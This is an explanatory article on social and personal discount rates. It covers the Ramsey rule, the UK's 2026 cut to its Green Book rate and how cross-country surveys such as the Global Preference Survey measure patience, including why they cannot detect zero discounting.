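# How much people around the world discount the future, and what the zero-discounters mean for long-term policy

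## What a discount rate is and what it means to have a rate of zero

A discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year it is delayed. Someone who chooses $100 today over $150 in a year passes up a 50% gain, so their discount rate on money is at least 50% a year. Someone who would wait a year for $105 has a rate of 5% or less. Someone who values $100 in a year exactly as much as $100 today has a rate of zero.

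Researchers have offered people choices like this since the 1970s, and the answers vary widely. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reviewed some forty studies and found rates from −6% a year to infinity, with no sign that the range was narrowing over time.

Governments need a discount rate too, because most public projects cost money early and bring benefits later. The rate a government uses to weigh the future effects of its projects is the social discount rate. In autumn 2026 the UK cut its headline rate from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026). A benefit 30 years away now keeps 41% of its face value in official calculations, up from 36%.

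### From a yearly rate to a weight

Those percentages are discount factors. A discount factor is the weight, usually between 0 and 1, that a benefit at a given future date receives. With a constant yearly rate r, the factor for a benefit t years away is 1/(1 + r)^t. If $100 now is exactly as good to someone as $120 in a year, the rate is 20% and the one-year factor is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. (Some economists define the rate as minus the natural logarithm of the factor, which gives 18% for the same person. The two versions nearly coincide at low rates.)

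| Yearly rate | Weight after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 3% | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |

A discount rate of 20% a year is not unusual in surveys about money over a year or so. Applied to lives over a century, that rate would make eight billion deaths 100 years from now count about as much as 97 deaths today. Hardly anyone believes that, which suggests that short-run answers about cash measure something other than concern for the distant future.

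### The Ramsey rule

A benefit may matter less simply because it comes later. It may also matter less because the people who receive it will be richer and will get less out of it. The Ramsey rule, which goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey, keeps these reasons apart:

discount rate on consumption = ρ + η × g

Consumption means the goods and services people use, measured in money. The pure rate of time preference, ρ (rho), is the rate at which people discount wellbeing only because it comes later. Some economists write it as δ. The elasticity of marginal utility, η (eta), is how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. With η = 1, an extra pound adds half as much wellbeing to someone twice as rich; with η = 2, it adds a quarter as much. Consumption per person grows at the yearly rate g, and economists call the product η × g the wealth effect.

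The UK's old rate was 3.5%. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), the independent study that the Treasury commissioned before the cut, sets out its parts: ρ of 0.5%, η of 1 and growth of 2%. The Ramsey rule gives 0.5% + 1 × 2% = 2.5%, and the Treasury added 1% for the risk of catastrophe. Consumption that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years. With η = 1, an extra pound is then worth half as much, which matches the effect of discounting at 2%, the growth part of the rate, for 35 years.

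Freeman and Groom lowered growth to 1.5%, since the old figure described 1949 to 1999, raised η to 1.25 and left ρ at 0.5%, which gives 2.375%. They subtracted half a percentage point for the chance of rare economic disasters, in which money set aside beforehand would be unusually valuable. They compared the resulting 1.875% with government bond yields, a survey and foreign guidelines, and settled on 2%. Adding 1 percentage point for project risk brings the total to 3%, of which only half a point discounts wellbeing itself.

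### A zero on wellbeing and a zero on money

A person with ρ = 0 gives a year of happiness in 2126 the same weight as a year of happiness now, but can still discount money. If η is 1 and the person expects consumption to grow by 2% a year, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 2%, and a pound of benefit a century away gets a weight of about 0.14. The weight is low because the recipient would be about seven times richer than someone today, not because the person is biased toward the present. If the person expected consumption to shrink by 1% a year, the rate would be −1%, and the distant pound would count for 2.7 times as much as a pound today.

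Conversely, someone who expects 2% growth, has an η of 1, and values a future pound the same as a pound now has a ρ of −2% under the rule. This person gives later wellbeing more weight than present wellbeing. "Zero discounting" is therefore an incomplete description unless we know whether the zero applies to money or to wellbeing.

A year without pain is not obviously worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so the UK's old guidance left the wealth effect out for health and used a rate of 1.5%. Freeman and Groom recommended dropping this special rate. They would convert health into money, let its value rise over time, and then discount as usual. If the value rises by 2% a year, the result is practically the same, so the appropriate rate depends on whether health itself or its monetary value is being discounted.

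### What else gets into an answer about money

Suppose a researcher asks a respondent with ρ = 0 what sum in a year would be as good as $100 today. The respondent expects prices to rise by 3%, expects to be 2% richer (with η = 1), and sees a 5% chance that the money will never arrive. If the respondent would spend the money on arrival, the answer is about $110.60. A researcher who didn't know about these expectations would record a discount rate of nearly 11%, even though the respondent has no pure time preference.

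Doubt about payment may be the hardest of these to remove. In a 1989 experiment by Benzion, Rapoport and Yagil, described by Frederick and colleagues, subjects had to imagine that a "financially solid" institute owed them money but was "temporarily short of funds". The subjects had also lived through three-digit inflation, and their answers implied rates between 9% and 60%. In another experiment, 82% of people preferred 100 Dutch florins immediately to 110 in a month, but when both sums had only a 50% chance of being paid, the share fell to 39%. One reading is that much of the preference for immediate payment is a preference for certainty.

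A pressing need for cash can also affect these choices. Someone with rent due on Friday may take a small sum now over a much larger one later and still care fully about next year. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, reports on a panel of 1,194 Americans who answered such questions between 1972 and 1974. The return they demanded for waiting fell when their household finances improved. Over the same period, the average demanded return rose by 35 percentage points, which inflation and tight budgets explain far more easily than a sudden change in character.

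A more basic difficulty is that people can earn interest on money they receive early. A person whose savings earn 4% should turn down $103 next year for $100 today, whatever their ρ, because the bank will turn the $100 into $104. If everyone reasoned this way, choices between dated sums of money would measure only the interest rate, and nobody with a savings account would report a rate of zero. Most respondents do not reason this way, since their choices usually imply rates far above market interest. They also don't behave as though they spend the money when they receive it, which nearly 90% of the studies that Cohen and colleagues sampled assume. In one experiment, more than half of the people who took a cheque immediately instead of a larger one two weeks later waited more than two weeks to cash it.

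The diminishing value of extra money affects estimates of discount rates even without growth. Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, gives the example of someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow. They may be impatient, or the second apple may add less pleasure than the first. Researchers disagree about how much to correct for this. Those who estimate the effect from people's choices about gambles find that the correction lowers discount rates a lot, while those who estimate it from choices over time find that it makes hardly any difference.

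Nearly all of these influences push the measured rate up. Frederick and colleagues suspected that if studies controlled for all of them, many choices would imply much lower rates of pure time preference, possibly zero. Some later evidence points the other way. Cohen and colleagues cite several studies in which people discounted food, drink and other things they could consume directly more steeply than they discounted money. Answers about money can therefore understate impatience as well as exaggerate it.

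### Whose wellbeing?

Even a perfect measure of ρ would leave open whose wellbeing it concerns. Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, separates discounting one's own future wellbeing from discounting that of others who will be alive in the future. The others include people who are alive already and people who are not yet born, and it helps to keep them apart as well. That leaves three questions:

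- How much weight do I give to my own wellbeing later in my life?
- How much weight do I give to the later wellbeing of other people who are alive now?
- How much weight do I give to the wellbeing of people who are not yet born?

A person can discount their own future without discounting other people's. A 25-year-old smoker may care little about the state of their lungs at 60 and still want the government to protect the children of 2100 as carefully as the children of today. Some reasons for discounting apply only to one's own future. I may die before my pension starts, which is a reason to discount my own old age but not other people's. Philosophers disagree even about whether it is rational to discount one's own future wellbeing. According to Frederick's dissertation, *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity* (2000), many see no rational basis for it, while some defend it by appeal to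 a complex view of personal identity. That defence concerns a person's relation to their own later self, so it does not carry over directly to strangers born next century.

Questions about private money measure, at best, the first of the three, while the case for a flood barrier or a carbon tax depends mostly on the other two. Asking people directly about future generations is also problematic, because their answers change with the wording of the question. *Measuring intergenerational time preference* (Frederick, 2003) showed this with 401 respondents.

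### Where a government could get its numbers

On the descriptive view, policy should reflect people's actual preferences, as revealed by their market behaviour or survey answers. On the prescriptive view, the discount rate should rest on ethical argument about what people now owe to people in the future.

*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) places two economists at opposite ends of the climate debate. Nicholas Stern's prescriptive approach led to a rate of 1.4%, and William Nordhaus's descriptive approach led to 4.5%. Damage a century away counts 25% as much as the same damage today at Stern's rate and 1.2% as much at Nordhaus's, a twentyfold difference.

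Researchers who take the descriptive view and use surveys need a way to draw out preferences that people may never have put into numbers, a process called elicitation. In a matching question, the researcher asks what future amount would be as good as a given present amount. In a choice question, the researcher asks which of two or more fixed options is better. In both cases the yearly percentage is usually an imputed rate, meaning that the researcher calculates it with a conversion formula and the respondent never states it.

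A single choice gives only a bound on the rate, so researchers usually ask a series, raising the later sum until the respondent switches to it. The first pair offered tends to pull later answers toward it. Most series also include only later sums that are larger than the present one, which may suggest to respondents that they ought to discount. These series cannot distinguish people who do not discount at all from people with a very low positive rate, because both pick the later sum every time.

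A single matching answer, by contrast, gives an exact rate, including an exact zero. But people often use a rule of thumb. Many multiply $100 by n when asked what sum in n years equals $100 today. The direction of the question also affects the answer. When Frederick and Daniel Read asked what amount in 30 years would be as good as $100 today, the median answer was $10,000, which implies a rate of about 17% a year. When they asked what amount today would be as good as $100 in 30 years, the median was $50, which implies a little over 2%.

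## The Global Preference Survey: 80,000 people asked about money now or later

Most experiments on discounting have used students or other convenient groups, usually in one country. In 2012, the Global Preference Survey put the same questions about money to roughly 80,000 people in 76 countries. No other survey of discounting comes as close to covering the world. Falk, Becker and colleagues, the economists who designed it, published the results in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018). The survey also measured risk-taking, altruism, trust and two kinds of reciprocity, but only the part on patience matters here.

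### How Gallup chose the respondents

The polling company Gallup interviews people in almost every country for its World Poll. In 2012 it gave Falk's team seven to eight minutes of the interview in 76 countries: 25 in Europe, 22 in Asia and the Pacific, 15 in the Americas and 14 in Africa. According to the team, these countries account for about 90% of the world's population and income. The median country had 1,000 respondents.

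Gallup randomly selected residents aged 15 and over. In most countries, interviewers followed a random route to a household and picked one member at random, for instance the person with the most recent birthday. In 18 countries, most of them rich, Gallup interviewed some or all respondents by telephone. It skipped Xinjiang and Tibet, and in the United Arab Emirates it interviewed only Emiratis and Arab expatriates, which excluded more than half of the country's adults.

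Gallup then weighted the answers so that each sample matched its country by sex, age and, where the data allowed, education or social status. These weights do not adjust for differences in population between countries. China and India together supplied about 5,100 respondents, some 6% of the total, although they hold more than a third of the world's people. Estonia, with 1.3 million people, supplied 1,004. To estimate what share of the world's people would give a particular answer, a researcher therefore also has to weight each country by its population.

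German respondents chose between 100 euros today and a larger sum in 12 months. Because 100 euros is worth more to a typical household in Kampala than to one in Berlin, the team set the amounts elsewhere to the same share of each country's median household income, rounded to keep the arithmetic easy.

Before the main survey, Gallup tested the questions on more than 220 people in 22 countries. Some, especially where prices had recently been unstable, said that their answer would depend on inflation or that they would always take the money now. The team therefore added "Please assume there is no inflation" to the question. Nobody can check how many respondents followed this instruction. The question did not ask people to ignore other reasons for wanting money early, such as an unpaid bill or doubt that the later payment would arrive.

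### Five linked choices

Each respondent made five choices between 100 today and some larger sum in 12 months. The first larger sum was always 154. Anyone who preferred the 100 today got a better offer next, and anyone who preferred to wait got a worse one. Economists call this a staircase. Here is how one respondent might go down it:

| Question | Offer in 12 months, against 100 today | Choice | What the choice implies |
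|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | today | rate of at least 54% |
| 2 | 185 | in 12 months | rate of at most 85% |
| 3 | 169 | today | rate of at least 69% |
| 4 | 177 | in 12 months | rate of at most 77% |
| 5 | 173 | in 12 months | rate of at most 73% |

The respondent in the table has a yearly discount rate on money of between 69% and 73%. The staircase draws on 31 different sums, from 103 to 215, so a list would have needed 31 separate questions to place this person as exactly. These sums divide respondents among 32 end points, numbered from 1 for the least patient to 32 for the most patient, and this respondent is at 12.

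The staircase saves time, but it makes the result depend heavily on the first answer. Someone who misunderstands the first question and takes the 100 can never record a rate below 54%, however patiently they answer the other four. The staircase also never offers a choice that could contradict an earlier one, so it cannot reveal who is confused or answering at random. Long lists of choices can reveal such people, and when the same economists gave students full lists, about 7% switched back and forth between the early and the late payment.

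### What the staircase cannot measure

The lowest offer is 103. Anyone who accepts it is willing to wait a year for a 3% gain, but might also have accepted less. The survey places all of these people at point 32, whether their discount rate is 3%, 1%, zero or negative.

The difference between 0% and 3% is small over one year but large over a century. The end point covering 0% to 3% includes both Stern's 1.4% and the UK's new 3%. The next one, covering 3% to 6%, includes Nordhaus's 4.5% and the UK's old 3.5%. So two of the 32 end points cover the entire range that governments and climate economists argue over, while 16 cover rates above 54%.

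Respondents in this survey had no way to state a discount rate of zero. Researchers have imputed any share of zero-discounters reported from these data, using answers about the respondent's own money over one year. The designers could have let respondents show a zero rate. The longer list of choices that they tested on students beforehand began with 100 today against 100 in 12 months, and anyone who chose to wait would have shown a rate of zero or less. The shorter staircase used in the survey dropped that choice.

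At the other end, a person who refuses 215 could have any rate above 115%. Someone who would have taken 216 gets the same score as someone who would refuse any later sum because they don't expect to receive it.

Falk and colleagues don't report how many people are at each end of the scale, where a researcher has to guess respondents' discount rates. They publish averages and a histogram of a combined score, and the histogram gives only a hint of those numbers. Scores run from roughly one standard deviation below the average to nearly three above it, so the average respondent is much closer to the impatient end than to the patient one.

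In Vietnam, 676 of 1,000 respondents would not wait a year for an 85% gain. This is the nearest thing to a count of people at the impatient end of the scale, and it comes from an error in the questionnaire that Falk and colleagues describe in their appendix. People who refused 185 should next have seen an offer of 323,000 dong, equivalent to 202, but they saw 246,000 dong, about the 154 they had already turned down. Their later answers were useless, so the team gave them all the same middling score of 4.5. Vietnam may not be typical, but the scale can crowd many people together at the impatient end as well as the patient end.

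### From answers to an index of patience

The survey's measure of patience combines the staircase with a second question, which asks people to rate from 0 to 10 how willing they are to give up something beneficial today in order to benefit more from it later. To make the two comparable, the team converted each answer to its distance from the average, in standard deviations. They gave the staircase a weight of 0.712 and the self-rating a weight of 0.288, then rescaled the sum so that the average across all respondents is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. When people skipped a question or stopped partway through the staircase, the team estimated the missing answer from the other answers.

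The result is an index, not a discount rate, as *Towards a representative social cost of carbon* (2024) points out before using it to put a price on carbon. A researcher who wants a value of ρ must impute one with a formula. Two people can get the same score even if one would wait a year for 103 but calls themselves unwilling to wait, while the other holds out for 125 but calls themselves very willing. A score of 0 marks the average respondent, who may well want a large premium for waiting a year, so it does not mean a discount rate of zero.

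### Who is patient, and where

Countries differ a good deal on this index. Of the 2,850 possible pairs of countries, 83% differ by more than chance would easily produce (at the 1% level). All ten of the most patient countries are in Western Europe or are English-speaking countries settled largely by Europeans, and the Scandinavian countries score especially high. The regional averages look like this:

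| Region | Number of countries | Average patience (standard deviations from the average respondent) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Canada and Australia | 3 | 0.73 |
| Western Europe | 11 | 0.49 |
| South and East Asia | 13 | 0.00 |
| Eastern Europe | 16 | −0.12 |
| North Africa and Middle East | 9 | −0.14 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11 | −0.16 |
| South America | 13 | −0.21 |

The last five regions are close together. South and East Asia's average is zero, but China, Japan and South Korea are more patient than their neighbours.

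Patience varies much more within countries than between them. Differences between countries account for only 13.5% of the variation, so knowing that someone is Swedish or Bolivian tells you something about their likely score, but not much.

Some of the variation within countries must be noise, since people misunderstand questions or would answer differently next week. Averaging over a thousand people removes most of that noise from a country's score but none of it from an individual's, so 13.5% understates the share of variation that lies between countries. The size of the error depends on how closely answers correlate when the same people answer twice. Falk and colleagues take correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 as typical for single questions of this kind, which would raise the share to somewhere between 22% and 27%. Even a correlation of 0.33 would raise it only to about 40%. Most of the disagreement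 about waiting for money is therefore among people in the same country, which national averages don't show.

Gender is one of three personal traits weakly associated with patience. Women score slightly lower than men overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. They score lower in 68% of countries, but the difference is statistically significant in only 32%. Austrian women score 0.29 standard deviations below Austrian men, while Afghan women score 0.27 above Afghan men.

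The link with cognitive ability is much more uniform. The survey was too short to include a test, so respondents rated how strongly they agreed that they are good at maths. In nearly every country, people who rated themselves higher were more patient. Each extra point on the 11-point scale is associated with about 0.03 of a standard deviation more patience. One possible reason is that people who find percentages easy are quicker to see that 125 next year is a very high return on 100, so the staircase questions partly measure arithmetic skill.

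Patience varies less regularly with age. The coefficients in Falk and colleagues' regression imply that it peaks at about 25, changes little until the mid-forties and then clearly declines, although they describe the middle-aged as the most patient group worldwide. Patience rises and then falls with age only in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while elsewhere it just declines.

### Saving, schooling and national income

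More patient people save more and stay longer at school, as they should if the index measures something real, because both mean giving something up now for a later gain. Of the roughly 15,000 respondents with data on saving, 26.7% had saved in the previous year. A person one standard deviation more patient than someone else in the same country was 3.8 percentage points more likely to have saved, or 2.7 points after allowing for income, age, religion and other traits. Patience also goes with slightly more education, at 0.07 of a level per standard deviation on a scale of primary, secondary and tertiary schooling. Both relationships run in the expected direction in more than 90% of countries, which is some of the best evidence that the questions measure the same trait in very different places.

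The link with national income is far stronger. Average patience alone accounts for about 40% of the variation in income per person (on a logarithmic scale) across the 76 countries. A country whose average is 0.1 higher tends to be about 30% richer. Allowing for climate, terrain and distance from the equator cuts that difference to about 19%, but patience still explains a good deal of the variation that geography doesn't. Trust between people, which economists had long connected with prosperity, is no longer statistically linked to income once patience is included. Countries with more patient populations also tend to have more years of schooling (a correlation of 0.65) and, much less strongly, higher national saving (0.25).

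Sunde, Dohmen and colleagues followed up with the same data in *Patience and Comparative Development* (2022) and found that patience is positively correlated with income, physical capital, education and productivity across countries, regions within countries and individuals. The relationship is steeper when the groups compared are larger.

The direction of influence is unclear, since patient people may make their countries rich by accumulating more, but rich countries may also make people patient by giving them stable prices, savings accounts and reason to expect that promised payments will arrive. Household income alone seems too weakly related to patience to explain the gaps between countries. Among people in the same country of similar age, sex and self-rated maths ability, those with twice the household income are only about 0.04 standard deviations more patient. The gap in patience between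 South America and the group made up of the United States, Canada and Australia is 0.94 standard deviations. Noise in the survey's income figures would lower the 0.04 estimate, but hardly by enough to account for the difference.

The remaining explanations are things the people of a country share. Patience is higher in countries that are far from the equator, have many Protestants, score high on individualism and have weak family ties. Rich Western countries tend to have all of these traits, so we cannot tell from 76 national averages which ones matter.

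In *World Savings Day on October 30*, a press release from ECONtribute, a research cluster in Bonn and Cologne, survey co-designer Thomas Dohmen nevertheless argued that good development policy should always try to encourage patient behaviour. The advice makes sense if patience causes growth, which the survey alone cannot establish. The press release also lists political stability and education among the things that may make people patient, so the influence could run from a country's conditions to its people's patience.

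### The test with real money

All the payments in the survey were imaginary. To test whether imaginary choices resemble real ones, the team had run an experiment with 409 students at the University of Bonn in the winter of 2010–11, before the survey. *The Preference Survey Module* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiment, and *Management Science* published a revised version of the paper in 2023.

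The students came to the laboratory twice, a week apart. In one session they chose between real payments today and real payments in 12 months, with returns from 0% to 60% a year. In the other they answered survey questions about patience. The gap was meant to stop them from simply copying their earlier choices, and about half did the experiment first. Each student addressed an envelope, and the researchers posted the cash either that day or exactly a year later, so that neither payment was more trouble to collect.

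From a large pool of candidate questions, the team kept the two that best predicted students' choices when real money was at stake. One was a list of imaginary choices between money today and money in a year, and the other asked people to rate their own willingness to wait. Together they correlated at 0.59 with the real-money choices, and a new group of 80 students also gave 0.59. For comparison, when 44 students did the real-money experiment twice, a week apart, their two sets of choices correlated at 0.67.

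The Gallup interviews were too short for a long list, so the survey used the staircase and a slightly different self-rating. This version explained about 30% of the variation in the Bonn students' behaviour, down from 34%. The weights of 0.712 and 0.288 also come from those students. They reflect how well each question predicted the students' real choices, and the team applied them unchanged in all 76 countries.

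So the questions are good at ranking German students from impatient to patient, but the correlation doesn't show whether the discount rates are right. It would be just as high if everyone's hypothetical choices implied twice the rate that their real choices did. That isn't a problem for comparing people, but it matters a great deal for turning the answers into a rate for public policy.

The stakes were also small. The early payment was 400 points, worth €3.20 at the experiment's rate of 80 cents per 100 points, and the best offer for waiting a year was about €5.40. A student might reasonably take the €3.20 just to be done with it, and people may treat a sum that size differently from €100.

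The real-money list also stopped well short of the survey's range. Its top return was 60%, which turns 100 into 169 when compounded twice a year. The respondent in the table above, who refused 169, would have turned down every delayed payment on the list, as would all 676 Vietnamese respondents who refused 185. For 12 of the staircase's 32 end points, the Bonn experiment has no real choices to compare with the imaginary ones.

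### Does the test carry over to other countries?

Falk and colleagues see no particular reason why the connection between imaginary and real choices would exist only among students, and they cite studies from 30 countries, rural Thailand and Beijing in which survey answers matched real behaviour. However, those studies tested the question about risk, not the one about patience. The team's own trial, with 10 to 15 people in each of 22 countries, checked whether people understood the questions and involved no real payments. In the published version, Falk and colleagues acknowledge that hypothetical survey questions can add measurement error.

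Doubts about future prices and payment raise measured discount rates, and these doubts are probably stronger outside Bonn. A farmer in Malawi or a day labourer in Haiti has more reason than a German student to wonder whether next year's money will arrive.

Later work is partly reassuring. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) reports that real and imaginary payments gave the same results in a laboratory study, an online study and a field study in Nigeria, which ranks 49th of the 76 countries in patience. Results from Kenya were more mixed. *Using Survey Questions to Measure Preferences* describes a repeat of the Bonn exercise with poor residents of Nairobi. Their imaginary money choices again predicted their real ones, but their self-ratings, which get 29% of the weight in the index in every country, did not.

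## Other international surveys, and what questions about money can show

Several other teams have asked people in more than 50 countries about early and late payments, using different sums, waits and kinds of respondent. Their country rankings broadly agree with the Global Preference Survey's, which suggests that the survey's ranking is not just a product of its questionnaire. The discount rates themselves are much less stable, because the same person's rate shifts with the length of the wait, the size of the sum and the difficulty of the question.

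### University students in 53 countries

Wang, Rieger and Hens (2016), in *How time preferences differ*, studied university students in 53 countries. The students chose between an early payment and a larger one a month later, and the researchers counted the share in each country who would wait. The students also answered matching questions about waits of one year and ten years, which show whether a person's yearly discount rate changes with the length of the wait.

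Suppose a student answers that $100 now is as good as $150 in one year or $1,000 in ten years. The student's discount rate is 50% a year over one year but only 26% a year over ten. At a constant 50%, the student would have asked for almost $5,800 in ten years. Economists call a rate that falls as the wait lengthens hyperbolic discounting, and Wang and colleagues found it in all 53 countries.

Many economists summarise such answers with two numbers, β and δ. They multiply a delayed payment by β once, and by δ for each year of delay. (This δ is a yearly discount factor, not the δ that some economists use in place of ρ.) The student in the example has a β of 0.82 and a δ of 0.81, so a payment loses 18% of its value for being delayed at all, and 19% of what remains for each year of delay.

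Countries differed more over short waits than over long ones, so surveys about a month or a year may exaggerate how much people disagree about waits of decades. National culture also helped to explain discounting, even after the researchers allowed for economic conditions. They measured culture using the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's scores for traits such as individualism.

### Five kinds of inconsistency in 61 countries

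In a study published in 2022, researchers put a longer series of choices to 13,629 people in 61 countries. Each respondent first chose between about a tenth of the country's average monthly household income now and 10% more in 12 months, which for Americans meant $500 or $550. Those who took the $500 were then offered $600 in 12 months and, if they refused again, $750. Those who chose to wait were offered $510 and then $505. The researchers repeated the series with payments that the respondent had to make, and again with gains ten times as large.

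This series measures low discount rates more finely than the staircase does, separating rates below 1% from those between 1% and 2%. But neither included a choice between equal sums now and later, so no respondent could show a rate of zero.

The researchers then looked for five patterns that a person with a single discount rate, applied to everything, should not show:

- **Size.** Someone takes $500 now over $550 in a year, but waits for $5,500 instead of taking $5,000. This was true of 13.8% of respondents.
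- **Gains and losses.** Someone takes $500 now over $550 in a year, but would also pay $500 now to avoid paying $550 in a year. At 40.1%, this was the most common pattern overall and in 49 of the 61 countries.
- **Present bias.** Someone takes $500 now over $550 in a year, but prefers $550 in two years to $500 in one year.
- **Framing.** Someone won't wait a year for an extra $50, but won't give up $50 to get a $550 payment a year early either.
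- **Subadditivity.** Someone discounts more over two separate 12-month periods than over the 24 months they add up to. The researchers applied a stricter test here, and 10.7% met it.

In all, 54% of respondents showed at least one pattern and 33% showed more than one. More than half therefore had no single discount rate.

Two of the patterns matter especially for public policy. Climate damage and floods are future losses, while the Global Preference Survey asked only about gains. If many people discount losses less than gains, a rate based on cash windfalls is too high for damages. Present bias can lead to time inconsistency, in which a person plans one thing for a future date but prefers another when the date comes, despite having learned nothing new. For example, someone who now prefers $550 in two years to $500 in one year may prefer the $500 once the first year has passed.

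### Income and inequality

The network also scored each respondent from 0 (always patient) to 19 (always impatient). Country averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. People in richer countries tended to score lower, and people in more unequal countries tended to score higher. But a respondent's income relative to the local median was practically unrelated to their score. In the Global Preference Survey, too, household income was only weakly related to patience within countries.

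The researchers concluded that a difficult financial environment makes people choose earlier payments, whether or not they are poor themselves. That fits the results, but inequality, low national income and high inflation often occur together, and 61 countries are too few to separate their effects with much confidence.

The respondents were also not typical of their countries. The network recruited volunteers through online discussions, social media and local organisations, which favoured younger, better-educated and somewhat richer people. The median country supplied 209 respondents, compared with 1,000 in the Global Preference Survey, and 29 of the 61 countries were in Europe.

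The results leave out almost half of the 25,877 people who began the survey. Many did not finish or answered too fast. An overlapping group of 6,141 people failed an attention check by choosing to pay a tenth of a month's income in a year rather than receive the same sum now. Careless or confused answers to such questions are evidently common online, and the staircase had no comparable check.

### How well the country rankings agree

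Gallup International's *The World is Divided on Financial Reward* (2022) reports a fourth survey, which asked 53,321 people in 56 countries to make one hypothetical choice between an extra month's income now and two months' income a year later. (Gallup International is not the company that ran the Global Preference Survey.) Worldwide, 46% took the early payment, 42% would wait and the rest could not choose. Everyone who took the early payment passed up a doubling of the money, so their discount rate was at least 100% a year.

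| Survey | Respondents | Wait | Yearly rates it can tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Preference Survey | About 80,000, mostly random samples | 1 year | 32 bands, from under 3% to over 115% |
| Wang and colleagues | University students | 1 month, 1 year, 10 years | Any rate, in the matching questions |
| 61-country survey | 13,629 online volunteers | 1 and 2 years | 6 bands, from under 1% to over 50% |
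| Gallup International | 53,321, representative samples | 1 year | Above or below 100% |

The most and least patient countries look similar across the surveys. In Gallup International's poll, only 16% of Swedes and 24% of the Dutch took the early payment, against 76% of Nigerians and 74% of Iraqis. The Scandinavian countries also scored high on patience in the Global Preference Survey. Japan was among the more patient countries in all three of the broader surveys. Argentina, which came last among the 61 countries, is in South America, the least patient region in the Global Preference Survey.

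Russia's results show the risk of relying on any one ranking. In the survey, 32% of Russians took the early payment, 20% chose to wait, and 48% could not decide. The low share who took the early payment makes Russians look patient, but about six in ten of those who decided took it.

Rieger, Wang and Hens (2021) compared the surveys more systematically in *Universal time preference*. Across the 40 countries that both teams covered, the share of students willing to wait a month correlated at 0.63 with patience in the Global Preference Survey. The students' choices therefore account for about 40% of the variation between countries in a survey that asked the general population different questions. The correlation was 0.54 for β and only 0.38 for δ. Because δ describes discounting after the first year, the surveys' results match least closely on the part of discounting that matters most for long-term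 policy.

Rieger and colleagues also used data from GLOBE, a project on national cultures that asked people both how far their society plans ahead and how far it should. Countries where people reported more planning were more patient in the Global Preference Survey (a correlation of 0.68 across 43 countries), but countries where people attached more value to planning were less patient (−0.54). So a country's patience about money is a poor guide to how much its people think the future should count.

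### Pooled data for 116 countries

Rieger and colleagues combined ten measures from six projects into one index for 117 countries and regions. A single common factor accounted for about 31% of the variation between countries. They advised against using the index to rank countries, because those covered by only one project tend to get extreme scores.

The newest pooled dataset comes from Becker, Borner and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences*. They found broadly similar patterns across the existing international datasets, along with systematic differences that depend on how researchers measured preferences. A summary on the 190 Research Blog, *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, calls the dataset Synthetic World Aggregate Preferences. The dataset covers 116 countries and draws on sources including the Global Preference Survey and the World Values Survey.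 Country rankings were very stable across the surveys with representative samples.

That stability is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because five of the six economists who built the dataset also designed the Global Preference Survey, one of its sources. Pooling also makes it harder to estimate how much people discount the future, because it mixes choices about money with attitudes to thrift and similar traits. A country's score shows its position relative to other countries, not a yearly discount rate.

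Becker and colleagues also found that the longer ago two populations shared common ancestors, the more they tend to differ in patience. This suggests that parents and communities pass patience on, though populations with recent common ancestors also tend to share climates and institutions.

### Debt, distrust and inflation

A person with a ρ of zero can look very impatient in any of these surveys. Someone might owe a moneylender at 5% interest a month, or about 80% a year. If they have to choose in the Global Preference Survey between 100 now and a larger sum in a year, they should refuse 177 and accept 185, because putting 100 toward the debt now saves them about 180 by then. The survey would record a discount rate of about 80%, although they only wanted to pay off an expensive loan.

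Distrust of the payer and expected inflation also raise measured discount rates, sometimes by a lot. Argentina's prices were rising by about 50% a year in 2021, so even a resident who trusted the payer completely needed about 150 next year to match 100 now. Many Argentines who turned down 110 or 120 next year may only have been protecting what their money could buy.

The 61-country survey found a strong link between inflation and discounting. In countries with severe hyperinflation, however, respondents discounted future gains extremely steeply but not payments they owed. Inflation alone would give people reason to take money early and pay debts late, since debts shrink in real terms. Doubt that promised money will arrive is a reason to take it early but no comparable reason to delay one's own bills, so distrust may explain the pattern better than inflation does.

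The evidence on debt is harder to interpret. Respondents with more debt discounted less, especially those with small and medium debts. One possible reason is that banks lend to people with steady incomes, so debt can indicate access to credit. Total debt also does not distinguish a mortgage from a moneylender's loan.

These pressures differ between countries, which complicates the rankings too. Rieger and colleagues tested whether their index predicted six national outcomes, including schooling, credit ratings and petrol prices. The index explained an additional 18 to 45 percentage points of the variation when they allowed for how much each country's economic growth fluctuated, but only 1 to 5 points when they allowed for income per person instead. Most of what the index predicts about a country can therefore also be predicted from its income per person.

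### The difficulty of the question

Even a respondent with no debts and full trust in the payer has to work out what a delayed payment is worth. In *Complexity and Time* (2024), Enke, Graeber and Oprea tested how much of hyperbolic discounting comes from the difficulty of that calculation. They gave 500 online participants two sets of 18 tasks. In one set, participants said how much money at an earlier date would be worth as much to them as, for example, $50 delayed by up to seven years.

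The other set involved no delay. Participants valued $50 after it was "shrunk" by 4% a given number of times, and the researchers would pay out the shrunken amount immediately. Each task had a correct answer, which impatience could not affect because nobody had to wait. For instance, $50 shrunk 12 times is worth $30.64, and anyone who valued it differently risked losing real money.

Participants made nearly the same errors in both sets of tasks. They undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times, just as people seem very impatient over short waits and less so over long ones. The measured yearly rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of waiting with real delays, and by 4.8 points, or 86% as much, in the shrinking tasks. Answers to the two sets also correlated across people at 0.34, even though only one set involved time.

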